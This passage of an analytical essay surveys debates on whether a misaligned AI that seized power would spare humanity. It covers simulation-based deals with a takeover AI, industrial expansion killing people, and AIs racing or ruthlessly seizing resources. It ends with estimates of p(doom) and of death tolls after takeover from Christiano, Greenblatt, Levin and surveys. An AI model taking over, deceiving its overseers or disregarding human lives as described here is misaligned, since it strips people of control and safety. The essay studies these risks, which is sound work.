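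There could also be several AIs, and only one of them would need large ambitions. Greenblatt expects rapid industrial expansion if even some of them want it, unless they all agree to stop or the others actively fight the ones that want it. Even if training produces modest goals, whether those goals would leave room for people depends on what the AI does with resources that are only slightly useful to it.

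### Payment from other powerful agents

An AI that gave people no weight at all might still keep them alive if somebody offered it something in return. It could store scans of their brains, for instance, in case it met aliens who wanted them. Soares finds this plausible, but he objects that people would then depend on the charity of aliens, who might prefer to trade for many other things. He also thinks most people would call it death if industry destroyed their bodies and someone ran a copy of them much later. Greenblatt replies that even if most aliens had other priorities, only a tiny fraction of powerful beings would need to care, because keeping people alive would take so few resources.

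Humans who succeed in aligning AI could also reward a misaligned AI for sparing people. Matolcsi proposes that if humanity builds an aligned superintelligence and spreads through space, it should create many simulations of civilisations that are about to build powerful AI. When a misaligned AI takes over one of these simulated worlds, the humans outside watch what it does. They give it ten real planets if it makes itself permanently unable to harm the people there before it tries to find out whether its world is real, and none otherwise.

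A misaligned AI in the real world could not be sure that it wasn't in one of these simulations. Suppose sparing Earth costs it one planet, and it thinks there is a probability q that it is in a simulation with this reward. If it values planets equally, it gains on average by sparing people when

10q > 1 − q,

which means when q is above 1/11, or about 9 percent. This is a form of acausal trade, in which agents who never communicate each act on a prediction of what the other will do.

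Keeping people alive might require an AI to give up much more than one planet. Ord estimates that a year's delay would lose about three galaxies, and ten planets wouldn't make up for that. Matolcsi proposes that humanity give the AI more in such cases, and thinks enough people would care about saving their families for humanity to give around a ten-millionth of all its resources.

One of Soares's objections is that humanity may already be so likely to fail that there are hardly any successful humans to pay. If success would have needed 75 coin-flip accidents to go the other way, the worlds in which people succeed would have only about one part in 4 × 10²² of the weight of those in which they fail. He estimates that the successful humans could then hardly buy a single star for those who failed, even if they paid with everything they had. Matolcsi answers that the successful civilisation need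 not have shared humanity's history until today. It might have diverged 200 years ago and still be similar enough to make the same offer.

Soares also suspects that the survivors would rather use their planets for something else. Some of Matolcsi's commenters agree that promises made now wouldn't bind the survivors, and one compares such a promise to a child's vow to spend all their adult money on comic books. Matolcsi replies that an adult might well keep a vow to spend a hundred-millionth of their money that way. Another commenter points out that a victorious AI could also run simulations, in which young AIs learn that sparing people brings no reward.

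Matolcsi acknowledges that an AI may ignore arguments about simulations, or may kill many people during the takeover because speed matters more to it than the reward. He also says his plan is a bad deal for anyone who cares only about total value, since it gives away ten planets in one world to save one planet in another. He supports it because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die. The plan would give up a little more value in the best futures to protect living people in the worst ones.

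Whether any of this would work depends on what the AI believes and how it makes decisions. It could work even if e were zero, so it is the only one of these hopes that doesn't require the AI to like people or even to have modest goals, but it is also the most speculative.

### Impatience, races and neglect

The estimates of what the AI would lose by keeping people alive assume that it cares as much about the distant future as about the present. An AI that instead valued everything 1 percent less for each year it had to wait would lose about 0.08 percent of its project's value from a month's delay. That is around 800 times as much as a weight of one millionth would justify. Even at a discount rate of 0.0012 percent a year, it would lose one part in a million from a month's delay.

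Greenblatt points out that most kinds of impatience would also make a takeover less likely, because the AI would care less about rewards that came only after a long struggle and would be more willing to accept a deal from people. The delay might also set the AI back less than it seems. Matolcsi suggests that a sensible AI would want time to verify its successors' goals before sending them to other galaxies. In the meantime, it could leave Earth alone and build its first factories on Mars.

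Races between AIs also increase what an AI would have to give up to keep people alive, because an AI that waited alone might lose most of its share of the universe to the others. An AI that gave human survival a weight of one millionth couldn't justify that loss. It might also have to build resource-intensive shelters for people while its rivals overheated the planet. Greenblatt has said elsewhere that he is fairly optimistic that AIs would coordinate before that happened.

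Competition could also eliminate kindness over many generations of AIs, if those that cared only about resources built more successors. A kind AI might avoid this by seizing resources as ruthlessly as the others and acting on its kindness once its position was secure. That would protect its values, but the people alive during the competition might die before it ended.

An AI could also want people to survive but fail to act on it. Greenblatt notes that human organisations are very bad at pursuing tiny priorities unrelated to their main work, even ones that need few resources, because each takes attention and planning. For example, an office's staff might prefer that the pigeons on the roof had water, but nobody puts out a bowl. He thinks AIs might be better at pursuing such priorities during a huge industrial expansion, and considers this kind of neglect plausible but unlikely.

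One commenter on *The Sun is big* warns that an AI might care about people a little, but not enough to keep them alive. Earth already provides air, food and warmth. If AIs were dismantling the planet, keeping one person alive might require an artificial habitat, and an AI willing to spend only a dollar on that person wouldn't build one.

### Care for a distorted version of humans

In the utility functions above, h stands for resources that go to people in a form they would want. An AI's own concept of helping people might be quite different, and then neither a large weight nor a favourable curve would protect them.

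Soares doubts that even humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He says he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if the money could instead help the fish grow into creatures that understood friendship. Similarly, he thinks an AI could spend even its smallest budget on the improved copy of humans he expects it to prefer.

An AI that tried to give people what they wanted could also ruin them. If it granted wishes, only the most careful people might choose wishes that left them alive and well. If it wanted to satisfy a baby's preferences, it would have to decide whether to let the baby grow up. Soares argues that an AI could care about the preferences of weak creatures in many ways, and that very few of these ways would give people what they would want after careful thought.

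Christiano answers that avoiding murder doesn't require anything so precise. Someone who tries to help a creature and learns that it hates the proposed help will normally try something else. People respect one another's independence without any theory of what everyone would ideally want. Soares says the exchange moved him somewhat towards thinking that an AI with more or less random values would keep people around and alter them to suit itself, instead of killing them.

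Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, worries instead that the AI's kindness might change as it learned more. Someone in an ancient society might be shocked that people today do nothing for the spirits that make plants grow. People today neglect the spirits because they no longer believe in them, not because they have become cruel. A superintelligence might similarly conclude that "the people who happen to be alive now" was a confused category, and direct its kindness at other minds. Greenblatt finds it implausible that humans would reach a similar conclusion themselves. He expects most humans would still want, after long reflection, to preserve existing people who wanted to go on living.

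How an AI would interpret kindness depends on its motives, and this matters more the more interested the AI is in people. Greenblatt counts it as death if an AI rewires people's brains so that they approve of it, even though their bodies survive and they say they are happy. Matolcsi would give an AI ten planets for leaving people alive and free, but only two for killing them and running faithful copies.

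Some commenters on *The Sun is big* discuss the milder possibility that people would live as pets. One argues that a happy pet is better off than a dead human, and that many people already lead worthwhile lives without providing for themselves. Another thinks people would struggle even to keep their own property, since dogs couldn't keep theirs if they had to trade with humans. A third objects that people who say AIs might care slightly about humans rarely add that this could lead to lives worse than death.

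## How much value is lost if people survive in comfort

Suppose a misaligned AI takes over but lets people live well on a billionth of the resources humanity could have reached, and uses the rest for something worthless. This could be a large improvement by the present baseline. How bad it is by the ideal baseline depends on how much good people could have done with the other resources, which is a question about both ethics and AI.

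A billionth of the galaxies that humanity could affect would be plenty for most purposes. Moorhouse and MacAskill put the total at 20 billion, so people would have 20 galaxies. If each galaxy has 100 billion stars, that is 250 stars for each of the 8 billion people alive.

### How value grows with resources

Let r be people's share of the reachable resources and V(r) the share of the best attainable value that they achieve with it. Someone who simply adds up good lives will probably think that value is proportional to resources, because twice as many stars can support twice as many people:

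V(r) = r.

People with a billionth of the resources then achieve at most a billionth of the value, however happy they are. Someone else might think that once a civilisation is large, varied and happy, making it larger adds less and less. One curve that behaves this way is

V(r) = r(1 + m) / (r + m),

where m is a small number that sets how early value levels off. People who hold a share m achieve about half of what is possible. The table also includes a humanity confined to the solar system, which would hold about 5 × 10⁻²² of the total.

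| How value grows | Value achieved with 20 galaxies | Value achieved with one star |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to resources | One billionth | 5 × 10⁻²² |
| Levels off, m = 10⁻⁶ | 0.1% | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Levels off, m = 10⁻⁹ | 50% | 5 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Levels off, m = 10⁻¹² | 99.9% | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Levels off, m = 10⁻²² | Almost 100% | 83% |

Value levels off in all of the last four rows, but in three of them people with one star still lose nearly all the attainable value. Diminishing returns prevent a large loss only if extra resources stop mattering much by the time people have as many as the AI leaves them. Value might also grow more and more slowly without reaching a limit. If it grew with the square root of resources, people with 20 galaxies would achieve only about 0.003 percent of the best attainable value.

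A happy life in a distant galaxy seems no less worth living because other galaxies are already full of happy people, which supports the view that value is proportional. But that view implies that people should take gambles that almost nobody would take. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a choice between a guaranteed wonderful future limited to the solar system and a gamble with a 0.001 percent chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise. If value is proportional, the gamble is roughly 10¹⁶ times as good as the guarantee. They grant that this can seem fanatical and treat it as a reason to consider views on which value has a limit.

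### Wonderful futures that miss most of the value

They call the guaranteed future in that choice "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people live in it at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War is over, nature has recovered and animals hardly suffer. People under a kindly AI might live much like this, except that they wouldn't be in charge.

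Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether a future in which people survive in comfort would be "mostly great", meaning worth at least half as much as the best feasible future. They conclude that on most plausible moral views it would not. If value is proportional to resources, the solar system is too small. More resources alone would not be enough either, because they expect the best uses of resources to be far better than ordinary ones. In a survey they cite, more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. That is weak evidence about what minds very different from ours could experience. But if Moorhouse and MacAskill are right, people who used 20 galaxies in ordinary ways would achieve much less than a billionth of the best attainable value.

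Moorhouse and MacAskill think that comfortable survivors do no better under most versions of the idea that value levels off, even though the idea seems to favour them. The most natural version limits the value of the whole universe, including any alien civilisations. If aliens already have a thousand times the resources humanity could ever reach and use them well, the curve with m = 10⁻¹², applied to the total, is almost flat by the time humanity adds anything. Everything humanity could do then adds only a tiny amount of value, and people with 20 galaxies add almost exactly a billionth of that amount. Without aliens, the same curve gave those people 99.9 percent of the value humanity could add.

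One can avoid this by putting an upper limit only on the value of the difference humanity makes. But someone who does this may choose a gamble even when the alternative gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of total goodness. They also have to decide how good and bad things combine. If the good and the bad level off separately, one star system's worth of suffering could cancel more than half the value of a civilisation that fills every galaxy. If they subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit, a future with a million good galaxies and a million equally bad ones is worth nothing. Adding one happy star system then makes that future mostly great, which Moorhouse and MacAskill find strange.

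These are good objections to particular formulas but weaker objections to the intuition behind them. A person can refuse the 0.001 percent gamble without having a formula, and proportional value also has a very counterintuitive result.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that a single mistake could ruin much of a future's value without making its inhabitants unhappy. People might treat conscious computer programs as property, or fill space with "happiness machines" that feel bliss but have no friendships and learn nothing. A future full of happiness machines would be excellent if only experience matters, but close to worthless if friendship and knowledge matter too. One contributor to the *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* notes that even today's world without any harm or pain might have only a tiny fraction of a great future's value.

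In a simple model of such mistakes, the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, a future at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48, but the average future is worth about 0.03. Only about 1.5 percent of futures are worth at least half as much as the one at the 99.9th percentile.

That figure depends heavily on the factors being independent, but a society wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably also think carefully about friendship and knowledge. If all five factors always had the same score, 13 percent of futures would be worth at least half as much as the one at the 99.9th percentile. Nobody knows how many factors there are. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* points out that with hundreds of them, the average future might be worth only 10⁻²⁰ times as much as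 a near-best one. It also objects that the factors never fall below zero, so the model leaves out futures that are worse than nothing.

### Averaging over moral views

Someone unsure how value grows with resources might average across the different views. In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 of the best feasible future if value has no limit, and 0.8 on each of two views where value does have a limit. If all three views are equally likely, the average is about 0.53, so common-sense utopia would barely count as mostly great.

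But this average is based on the assumption that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is equally important on all three views. If the gap counts for a thousand times as much on the view without a limit, the average drops to about 0.0017. Moorhouse and MacAskill lean towards giving that view extra weight. They point out that around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the affectable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. If the gap had to be the same size on every view, this discovery would have cut the unlimited view's influence on ordinary decisions to less than a billionth of what it was, which they think would be absurd.

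The weights can reverse a decision that matters to people alive now. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a cautious option, with a 90 percent chance of common-sense utopia and a 5 percent chance each of a near-best future and extinction, with a bold one. The bold option has a 70 percent chance of a near-best future, a 20 percent chance of extinction and a 10 percent chance of dystopia. Assuming that living people would share in either of the good futures, they do well with 95 percent probability under the cautious option and 70 percent under the bold one. Equal gaps strongly favour caution, but one of the two methods that Moorhouse and MacAskill find more plausible makes the bold option look far better. (The other narrowly favours caution.)

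### What the AI does with everything else

The calculations so far assume that the AI's share of the universe is worthless. Let v be the value of the AI's project per unit of resources, compared with the best possible use. If value is proportional and people use their own share perfectly, the whole future is worth

r + (1 − r)v.

If r is one billionth, an AI project only a hundredth as good as the best use still contributes about ten million times as much value as all the people do, so their comfort hardly affects the total.

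Soares's scale for judging futures makes this vivid. He set it out in 2022, with definitions that his colleague Rob Bensinger helped to develop.

| Category | Definition |
|---|---|
| Strong utopia | Achieves at least 95% of the future's potential value |
| Weak utopia | Achieves less, but is at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious human civilisations |
| Pretty good | Falls short of that, but is at least as good as filling the reachable universe with lives like a fairly happy person's in 2022 |
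| Conscious meh | Is worse than "pretty good" but no worse than an empty universe, and contains a lot of conscious experience |
| Unconscious meh | Has a similar value, but contains little or no conscious experience |
| Weak dystopia | Is worse than an empty universe |
| Strong dystopia | Is about as bad as physically possible |

Suppose people live in bliss on their 20 galaxies and paperclips fill the rest. If value is proportional, this future belongs in one of the two "meh" categories, along with a universe that contains only paperclips, because "pretty good" requires fairly happy lives throughout the reachable universe. A person deciding which future to live in would want a finer scale that separates the two.

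Keeping control does not guarantee a highly valuable future either. Soares guesses that if humans never built superintelligence, they would have a 50 percent chance of eventually losing their part of the universe to evolved aliens, a 30 percent chance of losing it to an AI that aliens had built, and a 20 percent chance of keeping it. He describes these numbers as rough and unstable, but they explain why he wants humans to build superintelligence eventually, even though he expects a misaligned one to do much worse than a random alien species.

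Christiano asked in 2018 when an unaligned AI would be morally valuable. He calls an AI a "good successor" if he would rather hand it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 90 percent chance of aligned AI and a 10 percent chance of extinction. If a future with aligned AI is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0, a good successor must produce a future worth more than 0.9. He mostly sets aside what would happen to people on Earth and asks whether they would approve of what the AI did with the other stars and galaxies.

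Christiano warns against confusing an AI that deserves kind treatment with an AI whose goals are good. A conscious AI might suffer if people mistreated it and still want nothing worthwhile for the rest of the universe. He thinks an automated PepsiCo spreading through space and maximising something like profit is just as realistic as the picture many people have of AIs as humanity's children, making strange art among the stars. He also worries that companies will design AIs to seem sympathetic, so that anyone who questions the AIs' goals looks heartless.

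Still, he thinks some unaligned AIs would be good successors. In his main example, people simulate the evolution of a civilisation and then give it control of the real world. If its history resembled humanity's, he would expect its values to be about as good. A commenter replied that this makes unaligned AI valuable only when it happens to share human values. That seems mostly right, and the example doesn't undermine the claim that human value is fragile, because it assumes a civilisation similar to humanity in the ways that matter.

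Christiano reluctantly guessed that the AI's own flourishing would make up for 25 percent of the expected value lost by building an unaligned AI. He added that more thought might move the figure down to 0 or above 90. By his guess, the expected shortfall in a future where people survive in comfort would be about 75 percent, compared with nearly 100 percent if the AI's project were certain to be worthless.

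*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggests that many low estimates come from picturing every unaligned AI as a paperclip maximiser. This claim rests partly on a Twitter poll, which is weak evidence of why people believe what they do. Still, an estimate of v should depend on what AI training is likely to produce, and a paperclip maximiser is only one possibility. An estimate that considers only that case is incomplete, though it might still be correct.

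People could have good lives while everything else is also put to good use. Forethought describes a possible deal in which current human values govern the nearby region of space and distant regions are used to produce as much value as possible. If value is proportional to resources, reserving a billionth of all resources for people would lose at most a billionth of the total value. That share would also satisfy someone who thinks additional resources soon add little value.

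People might be able to trade for such an arrangement with an AI that respected their property. A commenter on Soares's scale suggests that civilisations with unrelated values could gain a great deal from trade, because each may care deeply about details that don't matter to the other. For example, an AI that wanted a vast amount of computation might not care whether its computers also hosted happy minds. If hosting them took less than 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its resources, people could compensate it with half of their 20 galaxies. If value is proportional, people would gain far more than they gave up. But they would have to prove to the AI that they could deliver the galaxies, and the AI would have to prefer trading for the galaxies to taking them.

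### If preventing suffering matters most

For someone who cares above all about preventing suffering, and so doesn't mind a universe of paperclips, the comfortable future might be close to the best possible outcome. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that from some suffering-focused perspectives, settling other star systems could be a moral catastrophe whoever received them. The comfortable future would be a disaster, however, if the AI's project caused suffering. One commenter on Christiano's essay, who holds mostly suffering-focused views, explains how an indifferent AI might cause it. Pain seems to have evolved because it is useful for guiding behaviour, so an AI might build worker robots or internal programs that feel pain if that were the most efficient way to make them do their jobs. If one millionth of the AI's resources went to suffering minds, they would have about a thousand times the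 resources of the human population.

How likely an AI is to create suffering by accident depends on which systems can suffer. It might never do so if pain requires a rare and complicated kind of mind. But if very simple programs can suffer, an indifferent AI might create vast numbers of them. An outside observer could learn almost nothing about which of these futures had occurred from the survivors' comfort.

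A suffering-focused person also can't assume that human control would be safer. Humans already raise tens of billions of farm animals a year in conditions that Moorhouse and MacAskill describe as misery, and a human civilisation might take similar practices into space. Whether disempowerment is a loss on this view depends on who would cause less suffering.

### Another person's ideal future

If small differences in values make an optimised future worthless, the differences between people's values may do so too. Carlsmith considers this possibility in *An even deeper atheism*, whose title refers to a lack of faith in any mind but one's own. The extremal Goodhart argument says that a slightly wrong measure of value fails under extreme optimisation, and he observes that this isn't limited to any particular kind of mind. The argument was meant to apply to misaligned AIs, and he wonders how many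 humans it also applies to.

Some of Carlsmith's friends see nothing wrong with repeating one perfect experience forever, or with living in a machine that gives people wonderful experiences of things that aren't real. Yudkowsky used both as examples of futures that have lost almost all their value. If his examples are right, and these friends would keep their opinions after careful reflection, their ideal futures would be nearly worthless to him.

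Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to the train lines around San Francisco. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland it doesn't matter which line you take, but further on, one goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, on the opposite side of the map. Likewise, most moral theories agree that stealing from the poor is bad, but lead to very different places if someone follows them to extremes. Even people who care only about pleasure might disagree slightly about which pleasure is best, and each might see the others' perfect universe as a waste.

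One reply is that people would agree if they thought for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has properly defended. Yudkowsky argues that reality corrects an AI's beliefs but not its goals, and Carlsmith asks why the same wouldn't be true of humans.

Taken far enough, the reasoning implies that a person couldn't trust even their future self, because reading a book or falling in love might slightly change their values. It leads to the absurd conclusion that the only good future is one in which this person, exactly as they are now, becomes dictator of the universe. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion and says that Yudkowsky doesn't either. But he thinks the assumptions behind Yudkowsky's story lead toward it unless someone changes an assumption or adds a further claim about people.

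If value is fragile and people's values would still differ slightly after reflection, a future that someone else optimised intensely would be nearly worthless to you. Anyone who is sure that such a future would be good has to reject one of those two claims. But it's hard to be sure, because people get along well enough today when nobody has the power to rearrange galaxies, which doesn't show what they would do with that power. So the argument doesn't refute fragility, since someone can accept both claims and conclude that the danger comes from humans with that much power as well as from AI.

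Carlsmith still thinks many humans would do far better than a paperclip maximiser, including at letting others live. If he is right, either people would agree more closely after reflection than the argument assumes, or some differences in values are harmless even under intense optimisation. If the second explanation is correct, an AI's values might also differ from ours in a harmless way.

The loss also depends on how value grows with resources. Eight billion completely selfish people could hardly have more conflicting goals. If they divided the reachable universe equally, each would get two and a half galaxies. If the value each person gets is proportional to their resources, each gets about an eight-billionth of what they could have had as dictator. But if that value levels off within a single star system, everyone gets nearly all of it. Carlsmith points out that anyone who relies on this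 to explain why humans are compatible should also ask whether developers could give AIs values that level off.

Widening the argument changes how much an AI takeover would lose. Suppose you think that, by your standards, a future controlled by other people would be worth 1 percent of the best attainable future, and a future controlled by a misaligned AI would be worth a millionth of it. The takeover would then lose only about 1 percent of the best attainable value, because the other 99 percent was never likely to exist. But that loss would be 99.99 percent of the value you could have expected without the takeover. It would still be an existential catastrophe under Greaves's definition, which compares the loss with the loss from extinction.

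Carlsmith concludes that the problem has as much to do with power as with values. People have never relied on sharing exactly the same goals, and they can live with their disagreements partly because laws, rivals and other checks stop anyone from imposing their own goals on everyone else. He doesn't think this makes AI safe, since AI might destroy those checks.

One of his commenters argues that sharing the world with more beings whose values differ from one's own isn't bad from a selfish standpoint. If it were, population growth would be bad too, since each new person reduces everyone else's share of power. The commenter doubts that life would be better with 800 million people than with 8 billion, and likewise doubts that adding human-level AIs would make it worse. The argument is strongest for beings who trade with people and share their institutions. The commenter allows that it could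 fail if the AIs were warlike or formed a bloc against humans. If humanity held only a billionth of all resources, and held them by permission, it would already have lost most of its protection against either.

### Is losing self-government a harm to people alive now?

Besides missing out on what they might have had, people in the comfortable future would lose the say that many people today have in how their society runs. Their position would be like that of a family dog, which may be loved and pampered but has no say in whether the family moves to a city where none of the good flats allow pets.

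An AI could take away people's collective control but leave their personal freedom untouched. They might still choose their work, friends and religion but have no way to change the laws or replace the ruler. Whether this harms them depends partly on what makes a life go well. If only experiences matter, people who feel no worse are not worse off. If a good life consists of people getting what they want, those who want to govern themselves are worse off in that respect, even if they are comfortable. If political freedom is good in itself, people are worse off without it whether or not they want it.

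People can be worse off in one respect and still be better off overall. In the earlier example, life under the AI was worth 10 units, compared with 1 unit today. Suppose the 10 units don't account for the loss of self-government. If the value of self-government adds to the value of the rest of life, losing it would have to subtract more than 9 units to make people worse off than today. That is hard to believe when their whole lives today are worth 1 unit. But Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the ingredients of a good life may combine more like numbers multiplied together, as when severe depression spoils a life that is otherwise going well. If losing self-government multiplied the value of life by 0.05, the 10 units would become 0.5, and people would be worse off than they are today.

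A 95 percent loss seems too severe for most people. Many already live under governments they can't remove, and although they have good reason to resent this, few would say it takes away 95 percent of what makes their lives worth living. Compared with today, they would also lose less under an AI's rule than citizens of a democracy would. But they would lose the hope of change, because dictators die and people sometimes overthrow them, while an AI might rule forever.

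The survivors might not stay unhappy about the loss. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that future people could engineer themselves and their children to be satisfied with mediocre circumstances, and an AI could encourage this. If well-being means getting what one wants, the survivors would then have no grounds for complaint, though the same people today might be horrified by the prospect. The present baseline determines whose lives to compare, but not whether to judge those lives by what people want now or by what they would want later.

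Losing control also makes every other good less secure, which matters even to someone who cares only about experiences. Suppose a person has 50 years left to live and each year under the AI is ten times as good as a year today, but every year there is some chance that the AI stops protecting people and the person dies. On average, this person is worse off under the AI only if that chance is above about 17 percent a year. If life under the AI is only 20 percent better than today, the threshold falls to about 0.7 percent a year.

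## What estimates of "doom" measure

People who work on AI often express their fears as p(doom), the probability that AI leads to disaster. As Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out, some mean literal human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Someone who is almost certain that people will live comfortably under AI rule could therefore give a p(doom) close to 0 or close to 100 percent, depending on the definition they use.

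### Christiano's separate answers

Christiano was often asked how likely a really bad outcome from AI was, and in 2023 he published different answers to different versions of the question. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent. For the ten years after the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, he gave a 20 percent chance that most humans would die and a 46 percent chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future.

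The table splits the 46 percent total by whether most people die within the ten years. The "most people survive" column comes from subtraction.

| What goes wrong | Most people die | Most people survive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 11% | 11% | 22% |
| Other deadly events, such as a more destructive war | 9% | – | 9% |
| Other irreversible mistakes, such as a permanent dystopia | – | 15% | 15% |
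| Total | 20% | 26% | 46% |

More than half of the 46 percent therefore covers futures where most people are still alive after ten years. Christiano says a takeover might not produce an objectively terrible future, though he expects it to be pretty bad on average.

Christiano calls the 9 percent an "extinction probability" when he adds up the 46 percent, though elsewhere in the list it is the chance that most humans die. If a war killed five billion people and the other three billion rebuilt, most humans would have died but humanity would not be extinct. He also separates deaths caused by AI from deaths that come soon afterwards because AI has sped up technological change and another new technology proves fatal. He wouldn't describe the second kind as death "from AI", but he doubts that most people would find the distinction comforting.

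*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Christiano's 46 percent among estimates it introduces as extinction risk, although it then warns that definitions of "doom" vary. The list gives 20 percent for the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, so a reader would conclude that Christiano thinks extinction is more than twice as likely as Bengio does. But Christiano's figure for most people dying was 20 percent.

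He asks readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure, and says he might answer 50 percent one day, 66 the next and 33 the day after. The difference between his 20 and 22 percent estimates therefore isn't meaningful. The order of 20 and 46 percent is more secure, because the 46 percent is for every future in which humanity has messed up its future, and he includes in it the 20 percent in which most people die. Only one of his estimates, a 15 percent chance that AI systems built by humans take over, had much to do with his job.

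### From takeover to death

By Christiano's figures, most people die in about half of AI takeovers. In more detailed notes on these deaths for Redwood Research, Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, about 50 percent of the people alive at the time would die on average, with about a 25 percent chance of extinction. He defines extinction as the takeover leading to the death of every human within 300 years. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

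Industrial expansion contributes the most. Greenblatt starts with an 85 percent chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive. He gives about a 20 percent chance that this motive would be too weak, for instance because the AIs are impatient or racing one another, so the chance that it exists and is strong enough is 0.85 × 0.8, or roughly 70 percent. But he sees perhaps a 30 percent chance that the AIs care much more than a little, which lowers the 20 percent to about 15. After also allowing for AIs that might not want rapid industrial growth, he arrives at a 25 percent chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone.

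The takeover itself might kill most people or almost nobody. Weaker AIs would probably kill more people, because they would find it harder to be sure of winning otherwise. Failed attempts by other AIs might also kill many people before one succeeds. But an AI might spare people to keep human allies for a while.

Greenblatt considers hostile motives unlikely. Training data contains a lot about humans, so an AI might develop strong preferences about what happens to them, but he expects most AIs would settle on less specific goals after reflection. An AI might also harm people to threaten another agent that cares about them, and he notes that this harm could be worse than death.

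| Cause of death, given a takeover | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people die on average |
| The takeover itself, if industry doesn't cause extinction | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |
| Hostile motives | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |

If these causes are independent, the chance that humanity escapes all three kinds of extinction is 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.96, or about 78 percent. The chance of extinction is then about 22 percent, close to Greenblatt's estimate of 25 percent. In the 75 percent of cases without extinction, he thinks around 35 percent of people die. This adds about 26 points to the 25 from extinction, so the expected share of people who die is roughly 50 percent.

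An average death toll of 50 percent of humanity could mean either that half of humanity will die or that there is a coin flip between everyone dying and nobody dying. John Clark Levin, in a reply to Greenblatt, argues that the real possibilities look much more like the coin flip, with either relatively few deaths or extinction.

One of his reasons is that people would fight back if they saw that the oceans were about to boil. They would either defeat the AI before it gained a decisive lead or give it a reason to exterminate them. Billions could die as a side effect while the rest survived only if the AI cared enough about people to take over without killing them, but not enough to mind killing billions with its factories.

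Levin also argues that defences tend to hold and then collapse. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic, but deaths can rise more than tenfold once there are too many patients. He compares AI takeover to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. Few planes crash at the speeds and angles that would kill about half the passengers, and he thinks few combinations of an AI's abilities and goals would kill about half of humanity.

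The comparison with aircraft is weak because a crashing plane doesn't choose how many people to kill. An AI that wanted to end resistance could stop once people surrendered, as conquering armies often have. Levin's point about fighting back is stronger because it applies directly to cases where Greenblatt thinks industry would kill a large fraction of people but not all. But it assumes people would have some warning and could still do damage. An AI that already had effectively all power might be able to ignore them.

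Levin gives these probabilities for the future as a whole:

- 29 percent for extinction, or for a tiny fraction of humanity surviving in zoo-like conditions
- 8 percent for a superintelligence killing more than 1 percent of people but fewer than 99 percent
- 63 percent for it killing fewer than 1 percent

Levin's 29 percent can't be compared directly with Greenblatt's 25 percent, which assumes that a takeover has already happened. Given a takeover, Levin expects about 89 percent of people to die. His other figures give that result if takeovers happen only in the first two groups and half of humanity dies on average in the second: (29 + 8 × 0.5) / 37 ≈ 0.89. On this reading, Levin gives almost no probability to a takeover that kills hardly anyone. His high expected death toll would then depend as much on almost ruling out peaceful takeovers as on his argument that violent ones kill nearly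 everybody.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, puts the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at 35 percent and mostly agrees with Greenblatt about what would follow. Multiplying that 35 percent by Greenblatt's estimates gives about a 9 percent chance of a takeover that leads to extinction, and an average death toll of about 17 percent of humanity. Using Levin's 89 percent instead would raise the average toll to 31 percent.

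### What surveys ask

In *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, Bensinger (2021) reports estimates of lost value from 44 of the roughly 117 people working on long-term AI risk whom he surveyed. He asked how likely the value of the future was to be "drastically less than it could have been" because humanity did too little technical safety research. The median answer was 20 percent and the mean about 30. When the cause was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended, the median was 30 percent and the mean about 40.

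For the question about safety research, Bensinger asked respondents to imagine a similar world that had made an enormous effort, such as ten thousand well-coordinated researchers working for the equivalent of 200 years. He told them not to compare the future with one in which God handed humanity a perfect program. The imagined world is a lower standard than the ideal baseline, but comparing the future with it is still very different from comparing the future with life today.

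Respondents to the same two questions seem to have had different outcomes in mind. One, who answered 20 percent to both, found the wording confusing because it could describe either a future that was "great, far better than the present" but might have been drastically better still, or the destruction of the world. The respondent tried to compromise between the higher number they would have given for the first meaning and the lower one for the second. Another, who answered 96 and 98 percent, seems to have been thinking of instant death and paperclips. A third gave 50 percent to the question about AI systems, counting cases where an AI shapes people's desires into something arbitrary and then satisfies them.

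Carlier, Clarke and Schuett ran a similar survey at about the same time, but didn't specify the cause of the catastrophe. Their broader question should have produced higher numbers than Bensinger's, but the numbers were lower, with a median of 10 percent and a mean of 23 percent. They suggested that some respondents may have taken "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction, even though the survey explained the term. The two surveys may also have reached people with different views.

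AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, combines extinction and disempowerment in one question. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), its 2023 survey asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 researchers who answered gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question's wording.

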